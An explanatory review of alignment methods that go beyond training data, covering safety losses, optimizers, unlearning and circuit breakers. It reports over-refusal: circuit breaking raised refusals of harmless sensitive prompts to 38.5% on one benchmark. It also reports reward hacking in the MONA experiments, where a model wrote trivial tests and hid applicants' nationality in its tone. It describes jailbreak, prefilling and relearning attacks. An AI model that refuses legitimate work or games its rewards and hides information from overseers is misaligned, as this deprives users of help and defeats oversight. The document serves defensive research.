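# Alignment methods that cannot be reduced to data: changed losses, optimizers, internals and architectures

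## What can a training dataset deliver, and what needs more access?

Alignment methods are techniques for making an AI model behave as its developers intend, for example by refusing to help build a weapon. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, most of these techniques work during training. Many are data-only methods, which change nothing but the training text. A research group collects examples of good behaviour, and a developer adds them to a training run. Other methods need changes to the training program. Among these, internals-based methods read or change the numbers that a model computes inside itself while it trains. They are harder to share than a dataset, which one organisation can send to another as a file, because their code has to fit the other organisation's model, so it matters what the extra access achieves.

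### One training step

A language model is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights or parameters. Training starts with text. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each an integer. The model looks up a vector for each integer and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the work of one layer as a sum:

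hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

Here h is the residual stream, a running sum of vectors at one position in the text. The term a is the contribution of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and f is the contribution of a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. The vectors that the layers compute are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

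The training program then compares those probabilities with the token that comes next in the text. Boué (2025), in *Deep learning for pedestrians*, works through the calculation by hand for a small GPT-like network. The target is the input text shifted by one place, and the cross-entropy loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69.

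The program works backwards from the loss through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to compute the gradient, which is a measure of how much the loss would rise if each weight rose slightly. The optimizer then moves each weight a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient. In the simplest case the rule is w ← w − ηg, where g is the gradient and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Nobody sets a target for the activations in an ordinary run, so training changes them only as a side effect of reducing the loss on the outputs.

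### The stages of a modern run

Developers run several stages of such steps in sequence. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives unusually complete figures for a model with 375 billion parameters.

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The K2 model learned to predict the next token on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature. Midtraining keeps the same objective but uses more carefully chosen text, about 1.9 trillion tokens for K2, and increases how much text the model can handle at once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes midtraining as preparation for reinforcement learning because it instils habits, such as checking and backtracking, that the later stage strengthens.

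Post-training comes after pretraining and can include both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). In SFT, the model learns to reproduce example responses, usually with the same cross-entropy loss as in pretraining. In RL, the model writes its own responses, a program or a second model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The order of these stages varies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) traces the older recipe to OpenAI's InstructGPT, which began with SFT on roughly 10,000 examples and ended with RL. The K2 Team instead trained five separate RL specialists, merged their weights into one model and finished with SFT. Anyone who gives a developer a dataset therefore can't assume which stage will follow training on it.

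Last comes compression for deployment. Quantization, the usual form, stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware.

Three more tools recur across these stages. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes fine-tuning cheaper by freezing the existing weights, training pairs of small matrices beside them and adding each pair's product to a frozen matrix. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

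D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The KL divergence between two probability distributions is zero only when they are the same. As Lambert explains, developers often subtract a multiple of it from the reward in RL to keep the model near its starting point. Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher, using either responses the teacher wrote (off-policy) or the student's own responses with the teacher's token probabilities as the target (on-policy).

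### When a method reduces to data

A method reduces to data if some set of examples, put through the developer's ordinary training, would produce the same behaviour and robustness as the method. Behaviour means responses to the prompts that people usually send, and robustness means how well that behaviour holds up when someone deliberately tries to break it. The definition requires only that a suitable dataset exist, not that the developer can find or afford it.

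Two kinds of attack matter most for robustness. A jailbreak is a prompt built to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Evaluators report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests with which the model complies. A relearning attack targets unlearning, which is training that tries to remove a capability, such as knowledge useful for weapons. The attacker briefly fine-tunes the model on the removed material to bring the capability back.

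A model can behave well on its training examples without being robust, because the examples determine its outputs on certain inputs but not how it computes them. For example, a toy model decides whether to refuse a prompt based on two features: x₁ is 1 if the topic is dangerous, and x₂ is 1 if the wording is blunt. It has two activations, h₁ and h₂, and refuses with probability σ(4(h₁ + h₂) − 2), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Model A computes h = (x₁, 0), so its refusals depend on the topic, while Model B computes h = (0, x₂), so its refusals depend on the wording. In the training data, every dangerous request is blunt and every harmless one is polite.

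| Prompt (x₁, x₂) | In the training data? | A's activations | B's activations | A refuses | B refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, polite (0, 0) | Yes | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 12% | 12% |
| Dangerous, blunt (1, 1) | Yes | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 88% | 88% |
| Dangerous, polite (1, 0) | No | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 88% | 12% |

The two models have the same cross-entropy loss, 0.127, on both training prompts, so no loss on the outputs can favour A over B. An activation loss that measures the squared distance between a model's activations on dangerous training prompts and the target (1, 0) does favour A, because it is 0 for A and 2 for B. The difference matters because a polite phrasing jailbreaks B but not A, as the third row shows.

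Data could also close this gap. If the dataset included one polite, dangerous prompt with a refusal as its answer, B's loss on that prompt would be 2.13, compared with 0.127 for A. But someone has to anticipate that a dangerous request might be worded politely. The activation loss requires someone to know which activation represents what in the particular model, and that knowledge may not carry over to another model. For example, a model C that computes h = (0, x₁) behaves exactly like A on every prompt, yet its activation loss is also 2.

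Real networks can also produce the same outputs but respond differently to later changes in their weights. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns a colour, so the picture shows its output for every possible input. One network came from an open-ended evolutionary search and the other from conventional gradient training. Their hidden neurons looked radically different, and changing single weights altered the picture in far more orderly ways in the evolved network.

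If two language models give exactly the same probabilities on all inputs, then under a mild condition their last-layer vectors are the same up to an invertible linear map. This was already known, but *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that it doesn't extend to models whose probabilities are only nearly equal. Two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence while no linear map brings their last-layer vectors close together. The differences are in tokens to which both models give almost no probability, so they barely affect the KL divergence. Two models with almost no training loss can differ in the same way, and the team found such cases among image classifiers.

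The choice of output loss is part of the problem. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) shows that KL divergence limits the squared distance between two models' logits if no token's probability falls below some floor τ. The limit is the KL divergence times 4(log τ)²/τ. With a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, the size in the larger K2 models, that factor is at least 155 million, so the guarantee is practically useless. In tests on synthetic and image data, students trained to match the teacher's logits directly did better than students trained on KL divergence at preserving the concepts that a linear classifier could read from the teacher's last layer. These results suggest that a better output loss can deliver some of what seems to require access to activations.

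The most direct evidence on robustness comes from *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025). The team pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and an "oracle" of the same design on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's token probabilities on both languages until the KL divergence was close to zero. Those probabilities hold more information than any text dataset because they cover the whole vocabulary at every position. Yet when the team fine-tuned both models on Korean, the matched model relearned the language much faster than the oracle learned it, at every learning rate they tried.

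A second student in the same experiment was trained on the same oracle outputs but started from random weights, and it relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. Whether a method reduces to data therefore depends on the weights that training starts from. Filtering out the Korean before pretraining is also a data-only method, and it gave the robustness that training a finished model to match the oracle's outputs did not. The models were tiny and the attack was relearning, so the result does not settle what happens with jailbreaks.

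Larger runs show the same dependence on the starting point. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes the OctoThinker study, in which the same RL recipe strongly improved reasoning in Qwen models but failed on Llama models, which had seen less reasoning text in midtraining. The K2 Team had a milder version of this problem within its own model family. Its recipe for mathematical RL made the smallest model's outputs too uniform, so the team had to alternate mathematics with coding instead.

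### Levels of access

Methods differ in how far into the training step they reach.

| Access level | What the method touches | Example | What an outsider hands over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | The text that enters the run | SFT on refusals of harmful requests | A dataset |
| Rewards | The score for each response that the model writes | RL with an automatic grader | Prompts and a grader |
| Loss and optimizer | The formula that turns outputs into a loss, and the rule for updating weights | Gradient difference, which raises the loss on unwanted text and lowers it on wanted text | Loss code, settings and both sets of text |
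| Activations and gradients | The vectors inside the layers, or the gradients on their way to the weights | Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which pushes activations on unwanted text towards a random direction | Code fitted to the model's layers, settings and both sets of text |
| Architecture | The design of the layers | Mixture-of-value attention in *K2-Horizon*, which serves capability and not alignment | A new model design, and often a new pretraining run |

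The fourth row includes two well-known alignment methods. Representation rerouting pushes activations on harmful text away from their original directions, and gradient routing masks gradients so that chosen data update only chosen parts of a model. Transfer cost, meaning what another developer must spend, change or risk to use a method, tends to rise down the table.

Commercial training services differ in how much control they give customers. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* reference lists supervised training, training on pairs of better and worse responses, and RL with a grader that the customer supplies. A thread on the company's forum, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, discusses the end of that service. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a rival service that gives customers more control, letting them bring their own data, loss and rewards while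 the company runs the hardware.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Custom Loss Functions* explains how this works without the customer's code reaching the server. The server computes the log-probability of each target token and sends these to the customer's computer, which calculates the loss and its gradient with respect to each log-probability, then returns the gradients. The server uses them as weights in an ordinary cross-entropy loss, which gives exactly the right update for about 1.5 times the computation. A changed loss thus becomes a dataset with a number attached to every token. But the numbers depend on the model's current probabilities, so the customer has to recompute them at each step and can't send them once as a file. The customer can't use a loss on activations this way, because the customer's function receives only the data and the log-probabilities.

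Changing activations and changing weights are more alike than the table suggests. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) trained small corrections to the residual stream after each layer. They came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning while training 0.04% of the parameters. The two methods still differ, because if a layer computes x + WF(x), changing W alters only the second term, while a correction after the layer alters both. The tests measured accuracy on tasks, so they don't show whether the two methods produce equally robust models.

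Every internals-based method also needs data. RMU, like gradient difference, requires a set of unwanted text and a set of text whose abilities the model should keep. Unlike gradient difference, it also needs an instruction about activations, which the text alone cannot convey. That instruction does not guarantee a better result. When Lee and colleagues tried to remove multiplication and division from a model while keeping addition and subtraction, RMU left it with 62% accuracy on the skills to keep and 6.8% on those to remove. A method that used only output probabilities, making the model's answers to unwanted questions as uncertain as possible, left it with 80% and 1.3%. Under a relearning attack, both models quickly recovered what they had lost.

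## What do changed losses and optimizers add to the data?

A dataset determines what text a model trains on, but the developer still decides how much each token counts, which rewards affect which actions and how the optimizer updates the weights. Researchers have changed each of these to make models safer, without directly changing the architecture or activations. In several cases, a better dataset would have achieved much of the same effect.

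### Refusals that last beyond the first tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested a data fix and a loss fix for the same weakness. It found that safety training in Llama 2 and Gemma mostly changed the first few tokens of a response. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the 330 harmful requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark. Further into a harmful answer, its token probabilities were close to those of the base model, which had no safety training.

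The opening words of an answer largely determined whether the model complied. The base model complied with 68.6% of the requests, but with only 2.1% when given "I apologize, but I cannot" as the start of its answer. A prefilling attack does the opposite: the attacker writes the start of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. Against the chat model, this attack succeeded 42.1% of the time with five prefilled tokens and 57.0% with 40.

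A base model that has begun a harmful answer tends to continue it. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves that this tendency keeps training updates small at later positions. The proof covers SFT and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses.

The data fix consists of what Qi and colleagues call safety recovery examples. Each has a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and a refusal r. Training minimises

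−log π(r | x, h₁…hₖ)

where π is the probability the model gives to the refusal after that opening. Half the time k is 0, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 of these examples, mixed with harmless instructions that the original model had answered. The ASR for 40 prefilled tokens fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. Against GCG, an attack that searches for a string of text that makes the model comply, it fell only from 36.5% to 18.4%. General helpfulness barely changed.

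This fix is almost entirely data, but the loss has to cover only the refusal. Training on the whole response would also teach the model to write the harmful opening, so the data file has to mark which tokens count toward the loss.

The loss fix deals with a different threat, a customer who fine-tunes the finished model. For each token t in the customer's data, it replaces the cross-entropy loss with

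(2/βₜ) · log(1 + exp(βₜΔₜ)), where Δₜ = log π_aligned(yₜ) − log π(yₜ)

Here π_aligned is the original safe model and π is the model in training. The gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by 2σ(βₜΔₜ). This weight starts at 1 and shrinks as π makes the token more likely than π_aligned did. For example, once a token has become ten times as likely, the weight is 0.02 if β is 2 but 0.89 if β is 0.1. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so the model could learn new content without learning new ways to open a response. They also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, because the constraint has no effect at the start.

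The table gives the ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning, compared with at most 1.7% before it.

| Fine-tuning data | No defence | Warm-up only | Loss fix with warm-up | Data fix only | Both fixes with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful answers | 88.9% | 89.4% | 4.6% | 55.2% | 5.2% |
| Examples of total obedience | 79.5% | 44.8% | 8.1% | 53.9% | 3.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger phrase | 90.9% | 80.5% | 10.9% | 80.0% | 12.7% |
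| Harmless: summarising chats | 23.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Harmless: writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 3.2% | 3.8% | 0.9% |

For harmless fine-tuning, the new loss added almost nothing to the effect of the warm-up, and the data fix did about as well. For harmful fine-tuning, the loss helped a great deal, but it also needed the warm-up. Without the warm-up, the attack success rate (ASR) on the obedience data was 69.6%. With β at 2 for every token, the model stayed safe but scored only 2.1% on grade-school mathematics after training on it, compared with 37.4% when the constraint was concentrated on the early tokens.

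This loss, like the custom losses that Thinking Machines Lab supports, can't be sent as a fixed file, but it needs only the probabilities that two models give to the target tokens. It protects a model only when the provider controls the fine-tuning, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can use the ordinary loss instead.

Later work refined the diagnosis and found more ways to fix the problem with data. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that models still recognise harm internally deep into a harmful answer. The signal is clearest when the researchers insert the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn and read the activations there. The shallowness is therefore more in the model's output than in its internal representations. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) keeps DPO but presents the preference data in stages. Between tokens 20 and 100 of unsafe responses,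 its measure of how strongly training suppresses each token rose from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged over three models. A developer could adopt this method with a dataset and instructions for ordering it.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the conversation and commit to a decision before it replies, which spreads the effect of safety training across the assessment. Prateek Mittal, a co-author of the 2024 paper, says in Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper alignment is necessary but not sufficient. The modest result against GCG is consistent with his view.

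### A shorter horizon for reinforcement learning

In RL, the main danger is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the developers wouldn't want. Some hacks take several steps, with an early action setting up a later reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, a way to remove the incentive for these multi-step hacks even when nobody can detect them.

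Ordinary RL favours the action a in state s with the highest total of present and expected future reward:

r(s, a) + E[sum of later rewards]

MONA counts only the present step:

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

The term rᴵ is the immediate reward. The term rᴬ is approval, an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what happens.

Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Thorough tests get a reward of 0.9 and lead to code that gets 0.6, while trivial tests get 0.8 and lead to code that gets 1.0. Ordinary RL trains the model to write trivial tests, because their total reward is higher (1.8 against 1.5). MONA trains it to write thorough tests (0.9 against 0.8), because the code's reward doesn't count towards the choice of tests.

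Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. Another model graded Gemini's tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary RL, Gemini learned to write correct but trivial tests. It received more reward than under MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests.

In a second environment, Gemini had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan using only the rewrite. In the synthetic data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. Ordinary RL taught the model to hide nationality in its tone, for example by describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the team swapped the nationality labels, this model's accuracy fell sharply, but the MONA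 model's didn't. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. In one run the team accidentally rewarded such mentions instead, and the results hardly changed. The penalty therefore doesn't explain why the model hid the information.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and push in two boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked the released data on a neural-network agent and confirmed a hacking rate of 91.5% under ordinary RL and 0% under MONA.

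An outsider could supply the approval as a reward, but shortening the horizon requires control over how the optimizer assigns credit to actions. The experiments with Gemini isolate the effect of the horizon, because both versions received identical rewards and only the horizon differed. If an outsider had given a developer only the reward, training on it would therefore have reproduced the hacking.

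The change to the optimizer can be small, though. Heath's code cuts each run into short episodes and then applies a standard RL algorithm. An outsider who could define the episodes could do the same by making each step a separate prompt with its own grader. But the prompt for step two has to contain what the current model wrote in step one, so a fixed file of prompts would go out of date during training.

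The results also depend on how the approval is produced. Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the outcome as the approval. The hidden signals came back, because the trained model learned to influence the copy. Heath replaced perfect approval in Camera Dropbox with simple learned classifiers and saw no hacking, but the best agent did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. It had trained for 1,536 steps, while the original agents had trained for about a million, so it may not have learned enough to hack.

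MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as flattering the user. It also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of the time, because they thought those systems could do only limited harm.

### Flat minima and unlearning

The loss can also prepare a model for changes to its weights. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, adapted a method called sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights move slightly. They wrote unlearning as a contest with an attacker who can shift the weights θ by some δ of length at most ρ:

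min over θ of [ max over δ of L_forget(θ + δ) + λ · L_retain(θ) ]

L_forget is low when the model has lost the unwanted knowledge, L_retain is low when it has kept the rest, and λ balances the two. Finding the worst δ exactly would be too expensive, so each update takes two steps:

1. Compute the gradient g of L_forget and move the weights temporarily to θ + ρg/‖g‖, the nearby point where the unlearning should be weakest.
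2. Compute the gradient of L_forget at that point, return to θ, and update the weights using that gradient together with the gradient of L_retain.

This is roughly the same as minimising L_forget plus ρ times the length of its gradient, so it favours flat regions. For example, the losses 50w² and 0.5w² are both zero at w = 0, but moving w by 0.1 raises the first by 0.5 and the second by only 0.005. A relearning attack has to raise L_forget again, which requires a larger change to the weights in a flat region.

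The team tested this on Zephyr-7B, an open model, using multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The baseline was negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats the unwanted text as rejected answers. Lower accuracy means better unlearning, and guessing gives about 25% on four-choice questions.

| Relearning attack | Accuracy after NPO | Accuracy after NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% |
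| 20 examples, one pass | 43% | 30% |
| 60 examples, one pass | 63% | 55% |
| 20 examples, three passes | 63% | 41% |

General knowledge fell slightly, from 44% to 42% on the MMLU benchmark. SAM also kept the unlearning intact against an enhanced version of GCG, which weakened NPO without SAM. But 60 examples restored most of the lost knowledge even with SAM, so SAM would barely delay a determined attacker. ρ also needs tuning. The experiments used 0.01; a value of 0.001 gave little protection, and 0.1 interfered with the unlearning.

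No list of examples can specify flatness. Lee and colleagues showed that filtering the pretraining data can achieve the same goal, but only if the developer starts again from random weights.

### Does the optimizer change how long safety lasts?

For unlearning, the choice of optimizer matters even when the loss stays the same. Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, compared Adam, a standard optimizer, with cruder ones. Some used only the sign of each component of Adam's update. Others never computed a gradient and estimated it from the loss at randomly shifted weights:

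g ≈ average of [L(θ + μu) − L(θ − μu)] / 2μ × u

where u is a random direction and μ a small distance. Averaging over random shifts smooths the loss, which resembles what SAM does deliberately. The gradient-free optimizer unlearned less well at first, but its results lasted longer under relearning and 4-bit quantization. Alternating it with Adam gave both good unlearning and better robustness than SAM. Sophia, an optimizer that uses curvature as well as gradients, held up worst under quantization.

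Refusals are harder to protect when someone later fine-tunes the model. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 additional refusals, which brought the attack success rate to 0%, and then fine-tuned them on harmless instructions. It compared ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA and with ASAM, a variant of SAM.

| Model and number of harmless examples | Ordinary | ASAM | LoRA |
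|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 100 | 59.6% | 42.1% | 11.0% |
| Llama, 5,000 | 67.6% | 49.4% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, 100 | 67.5% | 24.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen, 5,000 | 57.6% | 34.2% | 16.7% |

LoRA protected refusals much better than the method that looks for flat regions. But ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 examples also cut Llama's MMLU score from 63% to 28%, close to guessing, so some of the lost safety came from general damage to the model.

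*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a reason why simple constraints fail over longer runs. Fine-tuning may begin in directions that don't affect safety, but the curvature of the loss gradually moves it into directions that do. A constraint that blocks only the directions that affect safety at the start will therefore miss the later drift.

*DataRx* (2026) finds that the learning rate strongly affects how much safety a model loses, and that higher rates usually give better results on the customer's task. *AsFT* (2025) penalizes weight changes that leave a narrow safe region, and it stays effective over a wider range of learning rates than two defences based on added data. This helps a provider who can't predict a customer's settings.

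Other changes to training have done worse on newer models. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) tested Vaccine and Booster, which alter safety training to make it harder to undo, on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the average harmfulness score was 0.70 with Vaccine and 0.72 with Booster, compared with 0.64 with no defence. SafeLoRA, which corrects the fine-tuned weights, kept the score at 0.36, but largely because the model did not learn the task, solving only 13.5% of the problems instead of 63.3%.

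Developers can also choose the optimizer for pretraining, where Muon now competes with AdamW, a common version of Adam. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) finds that models forget less when fine-tuning uses the same optimizer as pretraining. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) finds that whether Muon or AdamW is better depends on the amount of pretraining data. Both papers measure forgetting in general, so it is still unknown whether refusals follow the same pattern.

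A little safety data may be enough when the person fine-tuning the model is cooperative. Guo and colleagues found that 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. So few examples may have been enough because the fine-tuned model still had most of what it needed to refuse. Copying the final-layer activations from the safe Llama model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of its original preference for refusal over compliance.

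## How does circuit breaking reroute a model's representations?

Circuit breaking puts a loss on a model's activations. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan et al., 2024) proposed it as a defence against jailbreaks. A model with only refusal training can still write a harmful answer once an attack gets past the refusal. Circuit breaking changes the model's activations on harmful text so that it can't continue the answer coherently. Attackers can get the same answer with countless different prompts, so developers collect examples of harmful answers instead of trying to anticipate each attack.

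### The training procedure

The main version of the method, representation rerouting (RR), uses two sets of text. The circuit-breaker set holds harmful requests and answers, which Zou and colleagues generated with an uncensored language model. They removed examples that closely resembled the requests in HarmBench, the benchmark they planned to test on. Some models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already refuse most harmful requests, so a request can put them into a refusing state before they reach the answer. For these models, the team deleted requests and kept the harmful answers.

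The retain set holds text on which the model should not change. It combines ordinary conversations from the UltraChat dataset with XSTest, a collection of prompts for detecting exaggerated refusals. For Llama-3, the team added examples of correct refusals.

Training uses two copies of the model. One is the frozen original, and the other has LoRA adapters in every layer up to layer 20. Each step works as follows:

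1. Draw a batch from each set and run it through both copies.
2. On the circuit-breaker batch, compare the original activations h with the new activations h′ at layers 10 and 20. The rerouting loss is L_s = ReLU(cos(h, h′)), where cos(h, h′) = h·h′ / (‖h‖‖h′‖) and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
3. On the retain batch, measure how far the new activations r′ have moved from the original ones r. The retain loss is L_r = ‖r − r′‖.
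4. Update the adapters to reduce c_s·L_s + c_r·L_r.

The weights of the two losses change during training. At step t of T,

c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = αt/2T

where α is a constant. With α = 10, rerouting starts with a weight of 10 and the retain loss with a weight of almost 0. Halfway through, the weights are 7.5 and 2.5, and at the end both are 5. Training therefore disrupts the harmful activations first and gradually puts more effort into preserving everything else.

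Suppose the original vector for a harmful token is (3, 4) and the current one is (4, 3). Their dot product is 24 and both have length 5, so their cosine similarity, and the rerouting loss, is 24/25 = 0.96. If training turns the current vector to (4, −3), the dot product and the loss are both 0. Turning it further, to (3, −4), would make the cosine −0.28, but the ReLU keeps the loss at 0, so there is no gradient to turn the vector past a right angle. The vector's length doesn't affect the loss, so (8, 6) has the same loss as (4, 3). The retain loss, which applies to harmless text, is the distance between the two vectors. A move from (3, 4) to (4, 3) would give a loss of 1.41, and only a return to (3, 4) would bring it to zero.

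A real activation has thousands of dimensions, so many directions are at right angles to the original. The loss doesn't favour any of them, including any that would lead to a refusal. Under attack, the trained models often began a harmful answer and then produced meaningless text. Zou and colleagues traced this by giving Llama-3 the opening of an answer about making a bomb. The cosine between old and new activations fell sharply from layer 10 onwards, before the model had written a word of its own. In a test on Mistral-7B where hyphens broke up a drug's name, the activations changed only after the model had started writing.

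The data can't produce this effect without the loss, because in ordinary SFT the circuit-breaker set would train the model to write harmful answers. The rerouting loss also needs the original model's activations as a reference, so another developer has to compute them on its own model. For small models, training took 150 steps with batches of 16, which ran in 20 minutes on one GPU.

### The gain over refusal training

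The table shows the first results, from 2024, comparing two models that had only refusal training with the same models after RR. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite a request until the target model complies. The embedding attack adjusts the input vectors directly, which requires access to the weights.

| Test | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with RR | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B with RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
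| ASR, no attack | 12.4% | 1.2% | 57.8% | 4.9% |
| ASR, PAIR | 18.7% | 7.5% | 69.5% | 23.3% |
| ASR, GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| ASR, prefilling | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 4.9% |
| ASR, embedding attack | 80.4% | 9.6% | 92.1% | 15.7% |
| Average ASR, ten settings | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 9.8% |
| MT-Bench, conversation (out of 10) | 8.05 | 8.00 | 7.60 | 7.53 |
| Open LLM, knowledge and reasoning | 68.8 | 68.3 | 65.4 | 65.4 |

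RR's training included none of these attacks, and it barely reduced the capability scores. It also did better than adversarial training on text, which left Mistral with an average ASR of 31.7%. Gray Swan AI, the company where several of the researchers worked, combined RR with other controls in a model called Cygnet.

RR also worked against images altered to make a vision-language model comply with harmful prompts, cutting compliance from 91.0% to 14.3%. To test agents, which act by calling software functions, the team wrote 100 harmful requests and forced the model to begin its reply with a function name. RR cut compliance from 82% to 14%, while an instruction to behave safely cut it only to 78%.

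Later evaluations found that the first robustness figures for circuit breaking were too high.

### What the result depends on

Zou and colleagues varied the data and the loss separately and measured the average attack success rate (ASR) over six attacks. On Llama-3, the full method had an ASR of 2.5%. The ASR rose to 5.8% without the examples designed to get past the model's existing refusals. Removing refusals from the retain set lowered the full method's ASR to 0.6% but also made the model less capable.

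The choice of loss had a less consistent effect. RR grew out of RMU, which uses a random direction as its target. On Llama-3, training with the RMU loss failed to converge, and a loss that aimed at a new random vector at each step left an ASR of 9.7%. On Mistral, RMU gave a lower ASR than RR, 2.8% against 7.0%, but reduced the MT-Bench score from 7.5 to 7.1. RR's cosine loss was therefore more stable and preserved more of the model's ability, but it didn't always give the most robust model.

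A developer who uses RR doesn't need a list of jailbreaks but still has to anticipate what counts as harm. The team divided the training data into six categories of harm, trained a separate Llama-3 model on each and tested every model on all six. Each model was best protected in the category it had trained on. Training on broad categories, such as illegal activities, protected against other categories better than training on narrow ones, such as cybercrime. Mistral was less sensitive to the choice of training category.

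### Reading activations without changing them

A cheaper use of the same data is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. Zou and colleagues trained probes to tell the circuit-breaker set from the retain set. The probe checked every token of a response, and if it flagged one, the system stopped the model and returned a refusal. The team set the threshold so that the probes and RR refused about the same share of ordinary requests. Averaged over five settings, including one with no attack, the ASRs were:

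| Defence | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 32.6% | 80.6% |
| With a linear probe | 9.0% | 19.0% |
| With a small neural network as the probe | 6.8% | 14.3% |
| With RR | 3.1% | 11.2% |

The neural probe achieved 87% of RR's reduction on Llama-3 and 96% on Mistral, without changing the model's weights. Against the embedding attack on Mistral, it did slightly better than RR, at 13.0% compared with 15.7%. But the attacks were not designed to evade the probe, so the comparison favours it. Anyone who downloads the weights can also run the model without the probe. A company that serves its model through its own website may get much of RR's benefit from a probe, without access to the training run.

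### Refusals of harmless prompts

A defence can lower its ASR by refusing more often. To check for this, Zou and colleagues measured refusals on 500 non-toxic English requests from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They counted both the usual refusal phrases and garbled text as refusals. RR raised the refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral. Claude 3 Opus, a leading commercial model at the time, refused 20.6% of the requests.

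An outside check gave a much less favourable result. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a blog post written a few days after the release of the code and models, reported that refusals rose from 4% to 38.5% on OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The two results are compatible because most WildChat requests are clearly harmless. RR had little effect on everyday use, but it made the model much more likely to refuse legitimate questions about sensitive subjects.

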